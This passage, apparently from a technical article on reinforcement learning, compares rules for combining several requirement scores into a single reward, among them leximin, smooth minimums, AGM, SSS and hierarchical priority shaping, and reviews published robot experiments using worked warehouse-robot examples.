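Researchers met the same weakness earlier in work on fuzzy constraints, which a plan can satisfy to any degree between 0 and 1. The plan's overall score is its lowest degree, and the best plan has the highest overall score. In *Refinements of the maximin approach to decision-making in fuzzy environment* (1996), Dubois, Fargier and Prade call the resulting ranking "very coarse". Dubois and Fortemps use the term "drowning effect" for the way the lowest degree hides all the others. Bouveret and Lemaître, who study how to share goods fairly, give an extreme case in *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming*. The minimum is 0 whether everyone gets 0 or one person gets 0 and everyone else gets 1,000.

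Dubois, Fargier and Prade introduced two ways to break such ties. One, discrimin, ignores the requirements on which two outcomes score the same and compares the lowest of each outcome's remaining scores. Runs A and B have the same distance score, so discrimin compares 0.8 with −0.2 and ranks A higher. It still leaves some pairs tied. For example, the outcomes (−0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, −0.2) differ on both requirements, but each has a lowest score of −0.2.

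Leximin also ranks those pairs. It sorts each outcome's scores from lowest to highest, then compares the worst scores, the second worst, and so on until two differ. Run A's sorted scores are −0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, and run B's are −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1. They tie on the worst score, and A is higher on the second. Run C's worst score is higher than theirs, so the order is C, A, B, which a cautious manager would probably choose too.

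Dubois and Fortemps give a scheduling example in which the plan chosen depends on how the scores are combined. One job must finish before two others start, and each job has a preferred length and finishing time. Three plans differ only in the third job. Its length and finishing time have satisfaction degrees of 1/2 and 1 in the first plan, 2/3 and 2/3 in the second, and 3/4 and 3/4 in the third. The other jobs keep the lowest score at 1/2 in every plan, so taking the minimum ties all three plans. Leximin ranks the third plan first, then the second, then the first. Averaging would tie the first and third plans and put the second last.

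Leximin only breaks ties, however. Because the worst scores come first, it still ranks four violations of −0.19 above run A.

Leximin also can't serve directly as a reward, because no continuous function reproduces its order. Suppose a continuous function f did so for two requirements, with higher values for better outcomes. For any ε > 0, leximin ranks (ε, ε) above (0, 1) because the worst score in (ε, ε) is higher, so f(ε, ε) > f(0, 1). As ε shrinks to zero, continuity gives f(0, 0) ≥ f(0, 1). But leximin ranks (0, 1) above (0, 0), because their worst scores tie and the other score in (0, 1) is higher. This requires f(0, 1) > f(0, 0), which contradicts the previous inequality.

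Allowing jumps in the function doesn't help if scores can be any real number. Each score x would need its own separate gap between f(x, x) and f(x, x + 1), and the number line can't fit that many gaps.

A formula does exist when only finitely many outcomes are possible. Bouveret and Lemaître give one for n whole-number scores x₁ to xₙ:

−(n^(−x₁) + n^(−x₂) + … + n^(−xₙ))

Multiplying the warehouse scores by 10 makes them whole numbers, and the formula then gives about −16 for run A, −52 for run B and −1 for run C, which matches the leximin order. Bouveret and Lemaître warn that such formulas soon become impractical as the range of scores grows. With 15 requirements and 21 possible levels each, the largest and smallest terms can differ by a factor of about 10²³. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding would erase differences among the better scores.

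The alternative is to optimise several times. In an example from Bouveret and Lemaître, three objects can be shared among three people in six ways. They first maximise the lowest value that anyone gets, which leaves four allocations with a lowest value of 3. Maximising the second-lowest value then leaves three allocations, where that value is 7, and maximising the highest value leaves one, where it is 9. This method suits scheduling and allocation problems, but a policy-gradient method needs a number for each output.

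### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

Training and evaluation average scores over many runs, and taking the minimum before averaging can give a different result from taking it afterwards. Suppose that on half of its trips the robot hurries, arrives early and passes people too closely. On the other half it waits for everyone and arrives late. Its distance score is −0.6 on the hurried trips and 1 on the slow ones, and its delivery score is the reverse. Both scores average 0.2, so the minimum of the averages is 0.2. But every trip breaks one requirement with a score of −0.6, so the average of the minimums is −0.6.

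The table compares this robot with two others that have the same averages.

| Robot | Distance scores | Delivery scores | Minimum of averages | Average of minimums | Trips that meet both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails one requirement | −0.6, 1 | 1, −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | none |
| Fails both or neither | −0.6, 1 | −0.6, 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | half |
| Steady | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | all |

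The minimum of the averages is never lower than the average of the minimums. In each run, the minimum score is no higher than the score for any requirement, so the average of the minimums is no higher than the average for any requirement. A dashboard that averages each requirement over a week and highlights the lowest average can therefore make the system look better than it is, but never worse. The average of the minimums catches the first robot but gives the second and third the same value.

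With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The sum gives all three robots 0.2 either way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the equivalent for pass-or-fail criteria, showing that the expected reward depends only on how often the policy meets each criterion, not on whether it meets them in the same answers. Suppose a policy meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time. Its average score is 0.95, but the share of answers that meet all 20 could range from zero, if the failures never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. If the failures are independent, it is about 36%.

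For requirements that must hold on every trip, such as distance from people, the minimum has to be taken before averaging. Averaging first is reasonable for a requirement about averages, for instance if customers only care about punctuality over a month.

### Products and gates

Multiplying the scores together works only if none of them is negative, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Multiplying the warehouse scores as they stand gives 0.0008 for run B, which has four violations, and 0.0001 for run C, which has none. On the 0-to-1 scale, the products are 0.32 for run A, 0.03 for B and 0.09 for C. The average ranks the runs in the same order, so a product also lets high scores make up for low ones. It blocks a run only if a broken requirement scores exactly zero. For pass-or-fail scores, the product and the minimum are the same.

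When scores are multiplied, the slope with respect to one score is the product of all the others, whereas in a sum it doesn't depend on them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* obtains a similar result for groups of pass-or-fail criteria that must hold together. If the criteria are independent, raising one pass rate increases the expected reward in proportion to the chance that the rest of the group holds. The reward therefore rises most when a policy improves on the last missing criterion in a nearly complete group, and barely rises when it improves on an easy criterion in a failing group. This removes the incentive to collect easy points, but it can also leave a weak policy with little to learn from. If three other criteria each hold 10% of the time, improving the fourth raises the expected reward by a thousandth of what it would if they always held.

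Multiplying many scores below 1 also shrinks the result. Twenty scores of 0.9 multiply to about 0.12, the same as 19 perfect scores and a single 0.12. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* limits this by sorting each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, multiplying the scores within each group, and adding the results. This removes compensation within a group but still allows it between groups.

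A gate overrides the reward when a run breaks a named requirement. *CARE* (2026), a method for training language models on rubrics, writes it as a multiplication:

gated reward = ordinary reward × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

Each of the k named requirements has a score s, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failure sets the whole reward to zero. In *CARE*, the named requirements are the ones that guard against cheating.

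The designer has to decide what counts as a failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones, so that additional criteria can't make up for a failed essential one. Its gate closes if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. It also closes for faults of form, such as repeating text in a loop or mixing languages.

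The scope of the gate also matters. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives one dimension of its rubric a penalty score when the agent breaks a strict criterion, then averages the dimensions. If the penalty score were 0 and three other equally weighted dimensions scored 1, the total would still be 0.75.

A gate that sets the reward to zero after a violation can encourage violations if the ordinary reward can be negative. Suppose the robot scores 0.1 for keeping its distance but −0.5 on everything else, for an average of −0.35. Driving too close to somebody would raise its reward to 0. The designer must either keep the ordinary reward from going negative or set the gate's value below any reward the robot could otherwise get.

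### What each rule hides

The product below uses scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The gate sets the average to zero when the distance score is negative.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | What the result hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6 | −0.175 | 0.1 | a broken requirement among good scores |
| Minimum | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | how many other requirements the run breaks, and any change in them above the lowest score |
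| Leximin | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | which requirement has which score, and how far apart the runs are |
| Product | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.09 | whether one score is very low or many are slightly low |
| Gate on distance | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | when closed, the size of the distance violation and all other scores; when open, violations of the other requirements |

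## Smooth versions of the minimum

A smooth minimum is a formula that approximates the minimum but reduces shadowing and avoids the jump in the gradient when a different requirement becomes the worst. Every such formula differs from the true minimum for some inputs. An error can make a good run look broken if the result is too low, or a broken run look good if it is too high.

In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are the requirement scores and β is the sharpness setting. A higher β brings the result closer to the minimum.

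### Log-sum-exp

The most common smooth minimum is log-sum-exp:

−(1/β) · ln(e^(−βs₁) + e^(−βs₂) + … + e^(−βsₙ))

The exponentials make low scores dominate the sum. At β = 10, a score of −0.2 adds about 7.4, and a score of 0.9 adds about 0.0001. The logarithm then converts the sum back to the original scale.

The gradient with respect to each score is that score's share of the sum. In run B, distance, speed and delivery time each get about 30% of the gradient and load gets 11%, so fixing any of them raises the result. In run A, distance gets more than 99.9%, so shadowing still occurs when one requirement is clearly the worst.

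In *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) prove that log-sum-exp never exceeds the minimum and lies at most ln(n)/β below it. The error is largest when all the scores are equal. If they all equal s, the sum is n·e^(−βs), and the formula gives s − ln(n)/β. Run C's four scores are all 0.1, so the formula gives 0.1 − ln(4)/10, or about −0.04. This negative score wrongly indicates a violation, even though the run meets every requirement.

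| β | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.87 | −0.59 |
| 10 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| 50 | −0.20 | −0.22 | 0.07 |

At β = 2, run A ranks above run C, so high scores again compensate for low ones. At β = 50, the signs and the order are right, but a score only 0.1 above the worst gets less than 1% of the worst score's gradient, so most of the shadowing is back. The right β also depends on the number of requirements. Run C's result is positive only if β is above 14, and with 200 requirements that each score 0.1, β would have to be above 53.

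Dividing the sum by n before taking the logarithm corrects run C, which then scores exactly 0.1. But this adds ln(n)/β to every result, including those of runs with violations. Suppose a system has 200 requirements, one scoring −0.2 and the rest 0.9. At β = 10, the result is about +0.33, which hides the violation. Even with only eight requirements, the result is positive.

### The exponentially weighted average

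Another option is to average the scores and give low ones much larger weights:

(s₁e^(−βs₁) + … + sₙe^(−βsₙ)) / (e^(−βs₁) + … + e^(−βsₙ))

Run C scores 0.1, as it should, because an average of equal numbers is that number. The result is never below the minimum, so here the danger is a hidden violation. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, bound the error by

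(highest − lowest) / (1 + e^(β·gap)/(n − 1))

where "gap" is the difference between the lowest score and the second lowest. A violation that stands well apart from the other scores survives. With one score of −0.2 and 199 scores of 0.9, the result at β = 10 is still about −0.20. Small violations can vanish, though. One score of −0.05 and three of 0.1 give +0.01.

This average can also fall when a good score rises, because that score's weight shrinks. Run A is at least as good as run B on every requirement, yet at β = 10 the average is −0.200 for run A and −0.189 for run B. The gradient that Welikala and colleagues derive is negative for any score more than 1/β above the weighted average. For two scores of 0 and 0.3 at β = 10, the gradient on the higher score is about −0.09, so training pushes that score down slightly even though its requirement is satisfied.

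### Errors in longer formulas

A full STL formula also needs a smooth maximum, for "or" and "eventually". The simplest way to get one is to negate every score, take the smooth minimum and negate the result. With log-sum-exp, this maximum can be up to ln(n)/β above the true one. For example, if a robot waits just outside the drop-off area for 21 steps, with a score of −0.1 at each, the smooth score for "eventually arrives" at β = 10 is −0.1 + ln(21)/10, or about +0.20, even though the robot never arrives.

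Gilpin and colleagues avoid this by using log-sum-exp for the minimum and an exponentially weighted average for the maximum. Neither exceeds the true value, so the score of the whole formula doesn't either, and a positive score proves that the run meets the formula. The proof requires "not" to apply only to single predicates, because negating a smoothed score would turn an underestimate into an overestimate. Engineers can rewrite any STL formula in this form.

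The guarantee is one-sided, since a run that meets every requirement may still get a negative score. A lower β makes the score more conservative. In a simulation with β = 2, the robot stayed in its target areas for several extra steps. With β = 10, it found a route through a narrow tunnel that an overly conservative score would have ruled out.

Welikala and colleagues swap the two formulas to get the opposite guarantee, that a negative score proves a violation. They call this reverse soundness, and it suits falsification, where a false alarm wastes search effort. Both papers use "sound" to mean only that a positive score proves satisfaction.

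The 2023 paper also gives an error bound for nested formulas. At each level, the bound is the operator's own bound plus the largest bound among its parts. If four requirements must each hold for 1,000 time steps, log-sum-exp at β = 10 can be off by ln(1,000)/10 over time and ln(4)/10 across requirements, or 0.83 in total. A run that kept every margin at 0.1 throughout would score −0.73. Reducing the error bound to 0.05 would require a β of about 166.

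Errors of this size also occur in practice. Welikala and colleagues planned 50 robot paths for one of their simulated tasks by maximising a score that used log-sum-exp for both minimums and maximums. At a sharpness of 3, the smooth score averaged −0.739, while the true robustness averaged 0.182. The sharpness also affected which paths the planner found, with average true robustness of −1.213 at a sharpness of 1 and 0.416 at 9.

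### The arithmetic-geometric mean

In their 2019 paper on the arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM), Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta use different formulas for runs with and without violations. For scores between −1 and 1, the result is

- ((1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)…(1 + sₙ))^(1/n) − 1, if every score is positive
- (min(s₁, 0) + … + min(sₙ, 0))/n, otherwise

Varnai and Dimarogonas print the second line with a maximum in place of each minimum. This appears to be a slip, since it would give run A a positive score.

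AGM is sound because good scores count as zero once any requirement is broken. It gives run A −0.05, run B −0.175 and run C 0.1, which ranks them in the same order as leximin. Unlike leximin, AGM is a formula that a training method can use directly.

However, it jumps at the boundary between met and broken. If the distance score in run A were just above zero, the result would be about 0.60, six times run C's, but at exactly zero it would be 0. A robot that passes people with almost no margin can therefore still earn a high reward. Gilpin and colleagues point out that gradient-based methods aren't guaranteed to reach even a local maximum, because the gradient doesn't exist everywhere. Dividing by n also shrinks violations. One score of −0.2 among 200 requirements gives −0.001, which has the right sign but is easy to mistake for noise.

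### Six properties, and why smoothness has a price

Varnai and Dimarogonas list what they want from a rule for "and" that will guide learning:

1. **Soundness.** The result is zero or more exactly when every requirement is met.
2. **Idempotence and commutativity.** Equal scores of s give s, and the order of the requirements doesn't matter.
3. **Weak smoothness.** The result is continuous everywhere, and its gradient is continuous wherever a single score is the lowest.
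4. **Shadow-lifting.** When all scores are equal and not zero, the result has a positive gradient with respect to each of them.
5. **Boundedness.** The result lies between the lowest and highest scores.
6. **Scale-invariance.** Multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies the result by that number.

Log-sum-exp is not scale-invariant, which matters when nobody knows in advance how large the scores will be. If engineers convert every score from metres to centimetres but keep β = 10, the formula behaves as it would with β = 1,000 in metres.

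The third property requires only weak smoothness because no rule for "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. The proof needs only two requirements, combined by a rule f(x, y).

Suppose f has all three properties, and fix y at some positive value. By soundness, f is negative when x is below zero and nonnegative otherwise. Since f is continuous, f(0, y) must be 0. This holds for every positive y, so the slope of f in the y direction at (0, 0) is 0. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives a slope of 0 in the x direction.

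If both slopes of a smooth function f are 0 at (0, 0), then moving from (0, 0) to (ε, ε) for small ε changes f by much less than ε. This contradicts idempotence, which requires f(0, 0) = 0 and f(ε, ε) = ε.

Every smooth minimum lacks some desirable property. Log-sum-exp is smooth everywhere but isn't idempotent, and only its positive results can be trusted. The exponentially weighted average is smooth and idempotent, but only its negative results can be trusted. The table shows which of the six definitions each rule meets. Its last row is the rule that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed to meet all six.

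| Rule | Sound | Idempotent, commutative | Weakly smooth | Shadow-lifting | Bounded | Scale-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Log-sum-exp | positive results only | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Exponentially weighted average | negative results only | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| AGM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Six-property rule | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

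The minimum satisfies weak smoothness as Varnai and Dimarogonas define it, although they mark it as failing. Wherever a single score is lowest, the minimum equals that score and has a constant gradient.

### The six-property rule

Let m be the lowest score, and let rᵢ = (sᵢ − m)/m measure how far each score is from the lowest, relative to the lowest. The setting ν plays the role of sharpness. The result is

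- Σ sᵢe^(−νrᵢ) / Σ e^(−νrᵢ), if m is positive
- Σ m·e^(rᵢ)·e^(νrᵢ) / Σ e^(νrᵢ), if m is negative
- 0, if m is zero

The first line is an exponentially weighted average of the scores. The second line replaces each score with m·e^(rᵢ), which is always negative, so good scores can reduce a violation but never cancel it. Dividing by m makes the rule scale-invariant.

The six properties together rule out another that most engineers would take for granted, which is that improving a requirement's score should never lower the result. If two requirements both score 0.1, idempotence makes the result 0.1, and shadow-lifting makes it rise above 0.1 when one score rises slightly. But Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that any rule with the other properties must return to the lowest score, here 0.1, as the remaining scores grow without limit. The result must therefore fall at some point as the higher score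 keeps rising.

With ν = 3, scores of 0.1 and 0.15 combine to 0.109, while scores of 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.100, so a robot loses a little reward by improving its score on the second requirement from 0.15 to 0.9. The same effect ranks run B (−0.195) slightly above run A (−0.200). These differences are small but in the wrong direction, and no rule that meets all six conditions can avoid them entirely.

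### Grouping changes the score

In logic, "(p and q) and r" means the same as "p and (q and r)". A rule that gives both the same score is associative. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that shadow-lifting conflicts with associativity if the rule is also idempotent, meaning that combining two equal scores returns that score. Suppose one list of scores is (1, 1, 1 + ε) and another is (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε), where ε is small and positive. An associative rule can combine the equal scores first, which reduces both lists to (1, 1 + ε), so they get the same result. Shadow-lifting requires the second list to score higher because its middle score is higher.

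The argument relies on idempotence, so it does not apply to log-sum-exp, which is not idempotent. If β is the same throughout, log-sum-exp gives the same result however the requirements are grouped.

Under the other rules, the way requirements are grouped affects how much each one counts. AGM gives run A a score of −0.05 when all four requirements are combined in one step. Combining speed, load and delivery time first, and then combining the result with distance, gives −0.1. Adding the requirements one at a time, starting with distance and speed, gives −0.025. The requirements and the run are the same in all three formulas, but the near miss counts four times as much in the second as in the third. Reorganising a specification to make it easier to read may therefore change what the system learns.

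### Differentiable logics

The same problem arises when developers train a neural network to obey a logical property. A differentiable logic translates a formula into a function with a gradient, so that training can optimize it. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) compared seven such logics in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, using Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. None of the logics had all the properties they looked for.

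Their results show the conflict between idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting. Logics that use the minimum are idempotent and associative but lack shadow-lifting. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 is associative and has shadow-lifting, but it isn't idempotent, so stating a requirement twice changes the result. The six-property rule is idempotent and has shadow-lifting, but it isn't associative. Affeldt and colleagues proved that this rule approaches the minimum as ν grows, so in the limit it gains associativity and loses shadow-lifting.

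Checking the proofs by machine also exposed a gap in the proof of shadow-lifting, which Varnai and Dimarogonas had sketched only for runs in which every score is positive. Affeldt and colleagues proved that the rule has the property with negative scores too. They also found errors in their own earlier handwritten proofs.

DL2, one of the seven, scores a met comparison as 0 and a broken one as minus the size of the violation, then adds the scores. Run A gets −0.2, run B −0.7 and run C 0. Because met requirements score 0, they can't offset or dilute a violation, however many there are. But DL2 doesn't measure how comfortably a run meets a requirement, so it can't distinguish run C's thin margins from wide ones.

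### Whether a reward needs to be sound

Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, respond to the impossibility proof by giving up soundness. They start from an exact formula for the minimum of two numbers, which is their sum minus the difference between them, divided by 2. Their rule, smoothened summation-subtraction (SSS), extends this to n scores:

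(s₁ + … + sₙ − δ·erf(μδ)) / n

Here δ is the highest score minus the lowest, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs. The rule is the average minus a penalty for unequal scores, and the penalty grows faster than δ. With μ = 0.3, as in the paper, the scores 1, 1 and 3 give 1.26, and the scores 1, 1 and 1.5 give 1.14. To make the rule smooth, Singh and Saha replace the exact δ with a log-sum-exp approximation with sharpness 300.

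In run A, the scores add up to 2.4, δ is 1.1 and the penalty is about 0.40, so the result is (2.4 − 0.4)/4, or 0.50. Even if the distance score fell to −1, the result would be 0.12, still above run C. With more than two scores, SSS does not in general approach the minimum as its settings grow, although Singh and Saha state that it does. Run A would approach 0.325 instead.

The table compares the rules on the three warehouse runs and on the system with 200 requirements, where one score is −0.2 and the rest are 0.9.

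| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | One violation in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Log-sum-exp with the sum divided by n, β = 10 | −0.06 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Exponentially weighted average, β = 10 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| AGM | −0.05 | −0.18 | 0.10 | −0.001 |
| Six-property rule, ν = 3 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
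| DL2 | −0.20 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.20 |
| SSS, μ = 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

Singh and Saha argue that a reward doesn't need soundness because its sign doesn't affect learning. A specification may be too strict for any policy to meet, but the policy that comes closest may still behave well. A looser specification could lead to the same behaviour with positive scores. They consider smoothness more important, since a reward that changes abruptly makes gradient estimates noisy and learning unstable.

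They prove only a weaker form of soundness, which they call aggregate soundness. SSS is positive if every score is positive, and negative if the scores add up to less than zero. When some scores are negative but the total is positive, as in run A, SSS can have either sign.

They are right about the sign, but log-sum-exp's score of −0.04 for run C does no harm in training as long as runs A and B score lower, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Log-sum-exp always ranks a compliant run above a run with a violation if their lowest scores differ by more than ln(n)/β.

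But a sound rule also guarantees that every run that meets all the requirements with room to spare scores above every run that breaks one. SSS guarantees neither this order nor the sign. It ranks run A above run C, so a learner that can choose between them will choose A, the near miss. The robots that Singh and Saha trained with SSS nearly always stayed within their safety limits, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The result depends on whether breaking a limit would have helped the robot score well elsewhere.

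A monitor or an acceptance test takes its verdict from the sign, so an unsound rule gives wrong answers. Moving the threshold can sometimes help. With log-sum-exp at β = 10, a threshold of −0.1 accepts run C and rejects the other two, but no threshold on SSS accepts run C and rejects run A. A monitor that only reports a verdict doesn't need a gradient, so there is no reason to replace the minimum. Singh and Saha train with SSS but use the ordinary minimum to check whether the robots were safe.

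## What experiments with robots found

Several groups have trained the same simulated robots with different aggregation rules and compared the results. Most tasks have one to seven requirements. Which rule performs best depends on the task and on what the experimenters measure.

### A robot that visits two regions

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the minimum, AGM and their own six-property rule on a simulated robot that started midway between two small regions. The robot had to keep returning to both, so that its next visit to each was never more than four seconds away, while using little energy. The learning method simulated many slight variations of the current controller and moved it towards the ones that did best. In some runs, a second controller also steered the robot, weakly or strongly, towards the regions on schedule.

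Only one of the two plausible schedules is feasible. The other requires the robot to travel 1.11 units between the regions in one second, but its top speed is 1 unit per second. The table shows how often each rule led to the feasible schedule in 25 runs per setting.

| Rule | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
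| Six-property rule | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Among successful runs, the six-property rule satisfied the task 20–25% sooner than the minimum, but without guidance it succeeded in only 15 runs, compared with 21 for the minimum. An engineer who restarts after each failure would need about 1.7 attempts on average with the six-property rule and 1.2 with the minimum, and the extra attempts would more than cancel the gain in speed. The gap in reliability could be due to chance, since two equally reliable rules would differ this much about 11% of the time.

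The minimum did best when the learner explored without guidance, which is the setting where shadow-lifting is supposed to help. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that learning with AGM often settles on the impossible schedule because AGM rewards partial improvements too strongly. The six-property rule also rewards partial improvements, though less strongly, so it may have a milder form of the same problem. They add that their learning method probably works poorly with AGM's jump at zero.

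### Six walking, hopping and swimming robots

Singh and Saha trained six simulated robots with five rules, including their own SSS. Each robot had to move forward, and all but one also had safety limits. The one-legged Hopper, for example, had to exceed a speed of 0.5 at least once in every 15-step window, keep its height above 0.7 and keep its angle below 1. They tested each trained controller from 100 random seeds and counted a run as safe if the robot never broke a safety limit. The table shows the average distance in metres, followed by the number of safe runs out of 100.

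| Rule | Hopper | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12.08, 99 safe | 8.56, 99 safe | −1.59, 100 safe |
| AGM | 12.72, 0 safe | −0.07, 0 safe | 0.78, 100 safe |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 1 | 0.02, 0 safe | −0.08, 0 safe | 0.25, 100 safe |
| Six-property rule, ν = 3 | 13.99, 100 safe | −4.53, 94 safe | 0.05, 3 safe |
| SSS | 17.25, 100 safe | 18.71, 100 safe | 7.18, 99 safe |

SSS covered the most distance on all six robots and was safe in at least 99 runs wherever there were safety limits. The minimum was also safe in at least 99 runs in those cases, but its robots moved much less. Its Walker went less than half as far as the SSS Walker, and its Swimmer ended up behind its starting point.

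However, distance was not one of the requirements. Singh and Saha also report each robot's average robustness over time, calculated with the ordinary minimum. On Walker it was 0.71 after training with the minimum and 0.59 after training with SSS. On the other four robots with safety limits, the two results differed by at most 0.02. Robots trained with the minimum therefore met the specifications about as well as those trained with SSS, or better. Once a robot's speed margin is larger than its smallest safety margin, going faster no longer raises the minimum. SSS is closer to an average, so it keeps rewarding extra speed.

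The Swimmer's result points to a weak specification, which requires forward speed only at some moment in each window. The Swimmer's average robustness with the minimum was 0.37, which is possible only if it regularly swam forward at well over the required speed of 0.1. It still moved backward overall, so it must have drifted back between those moments.

An average over time can hide safety violations. The Hopper's average robustness with AGM was 0.58, not far below the 0.69 with SSS, but with AGM it broke a safety limit in all 100 runs.

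The HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had only a speed requirement. It covered 542 m with SSS, 308 m with the minimum and 112 m with log-sum-exp. With no other requirements to combine, these differences can only come from how the rules combine scores over time. For "eventually", the ordinary rule counts only the fastest moment in each window, while SSS uses something close to the window's average, which rewards running fast throughout. Part of SSS's lead on the other robots probably has the same cause and has little to do with shadowing between requirements.

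### How fair the comparison was

The results for log-sum-exp are weak evidence about the formula in general, because β = 1 makes it a poor approximation of the minimum. At the start of one Hopper run, the margins were −0.44 for speed, 0.52 for height and 0.90 for angle. If they stayed there for a whole window, the minimum would put all of the gradient on speed, the only broken requirement. By the printed formula, log-sum-exp at β = 1 would put about 0.5% on speed and the rest on the safety scores, so the signal would barely train the robot to start moving.

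Singh and Saha took β = 1 and ν = 3 from earlier papers, but they tuned the two settings of SSS on the robots they were testing. They report results from longer training only for SSS, which improved further on HalfCheetah and Swimmer. They used the 100 seeds to test a controller that was already trained, so the spread between seeds doesn't measure how much the result would change if they trained again.

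The AGM they tested may also differ from the published formula. The formula always gives a result between the lowest and highest scores, but they report an AGM score of −2.01 for the Hopper margins above, far below the lowest margin.

### Building priorities into one reward

Another way to combine requirements is to count a less important one only to the extent that the robot meets the more important ones. Aguilar, Berducci and colleagues (2021), in *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards*, built a reward on this principle, and Berducci and colleagues developed it into hierarchical potential-based reward shaping (HPRS). HPRS works in four steps:

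1. The engineer labels each requirement as safety, target or comfort. Safety ranks highest and comfort lowest, and a task has exactly one target.
2. At each moment, every requirement gets a score between 0 and 1. A safety requirement scores 1 if the robot meets it and 0 if not. Target and comfort requirements score 1 when met and less as the violation grows.
3. HPRS multiplies each score by the scores of all requirements in higher classes, then adds up the results. The total is called the potential.
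4. The reward for a step is 1 if the robot has reached the target and 0 otherwise, plus the change in potential since the previous step.

In their example of a car on a walled track, r₁ is the score for avoiding the walls, r₂ is the fraction of the lap completed, and r₃ to r₇ are comfort scores. The potential is

r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂(r₃ + r₄ + r₅ + r₆ + r₇)

A car that is halfway round the track with a perfectly comfortable ride has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4. If it hits a wall, r₁ becomes 0 and it loses all 4. At the starting line r₂ is 0, so comfort doesn't count yet.

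The changes in potential over a run add up to the last potential minus the first. Berducci and colleagues use this kind of reward because it does not change which policy is best. Their proof covers runs without discounting, where later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but four of their eight tasks used a discount of 0.99. The result also requires every run to end at the same potential, such as zero, a condition the proof does not state.

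Under this guarantee, the comfort terms can't make a smoother policy score higher than another that reaches the target equally reliably, because the underlying reward depends only on reaching the target. They can only make the smoother policy easier to find during training.

### Results with priorities

Aguilar and colleagues trained robots with the 2021 version on four tasks and compared success rates on two of them, which have five requirements each. In one, a cart balancing a pole must let the pole tilt dangerously to pass under an obstacle and reach its target. In the other, a spacecraft has to land near an obstacle. The table shows the share of 250 test runs that met all the safety requirements and the share that also reached the target.

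| Reward | Cart: safe | Cart: safe and on target | Lander: safe | Lander: safe and on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task's original reward | 44.4% | 44.4% | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| Minimum, given at the end of the run | 0% | 0% | 98.0% | 0.4% |
| Weighted sum | 93.2% | 0% | 90.8% | 6.4% |
| Priorities, with the minimum inside each class | 53.2% | 0% | 98.4% | 69.6% |
| Priorities | 78.8% | 58.8% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

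Training with priorities led to complete success most often on both tasks. The cart trained with the weighted sum was the safest, but only because it never tried to pass the obstacle. The cart trained with priorities did try, and it broke a safety requirement in 21% of runs, so ranking safety first inside a reward doesn't guarantee the safest behaviour. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses HPRS only for target and comfort requirements and makes safety a separate constraint.

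The minimum did badly, but it was also the only rule that gave no reward until the end of the run, so late feedback may explain much of its failure. The last two rows are easier to compare because, for the cart, they differ only in how they combine the three safety requirements. Success rose from 0% to 58.8% between them. Each figure comes from five training runs, so luck may account for some of the difference.

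The 2025 study covered eight tasks with ten training runs each. HPRS was close to the best method on every task. Robots trained with robustness-based rewards either rushed unsafely towards the target or were so cautious that they never finished. Weighted sums did well on some tasks and poorly on others, such as a two-legged walker. Berducci and colleagues also ran an HPRS policy on a real one-tenth-scale car, which drove a full lap.

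In the 2021 experiments, the two-legged walker kept its body at a comfortable angle on rough ground 98.7% of the time with the comfort terms and 88.2% of the time without them.

To compare methods, Berducci and colleagues give each run 1 point for safety, ½ for reaching the target and up to ¼ for comfort. Only a safe run can score 1 or more, so a single run's score shows whether it was safe, but an average over many runs doesn't show whether they all were. An average of 1 could mean that the robot is always safe but never reaches the target and never drives comfortably, or that it does everything perfectly in four runs out of seven and fails at everything in the other three.

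### Why a summed reward misses the worst moment

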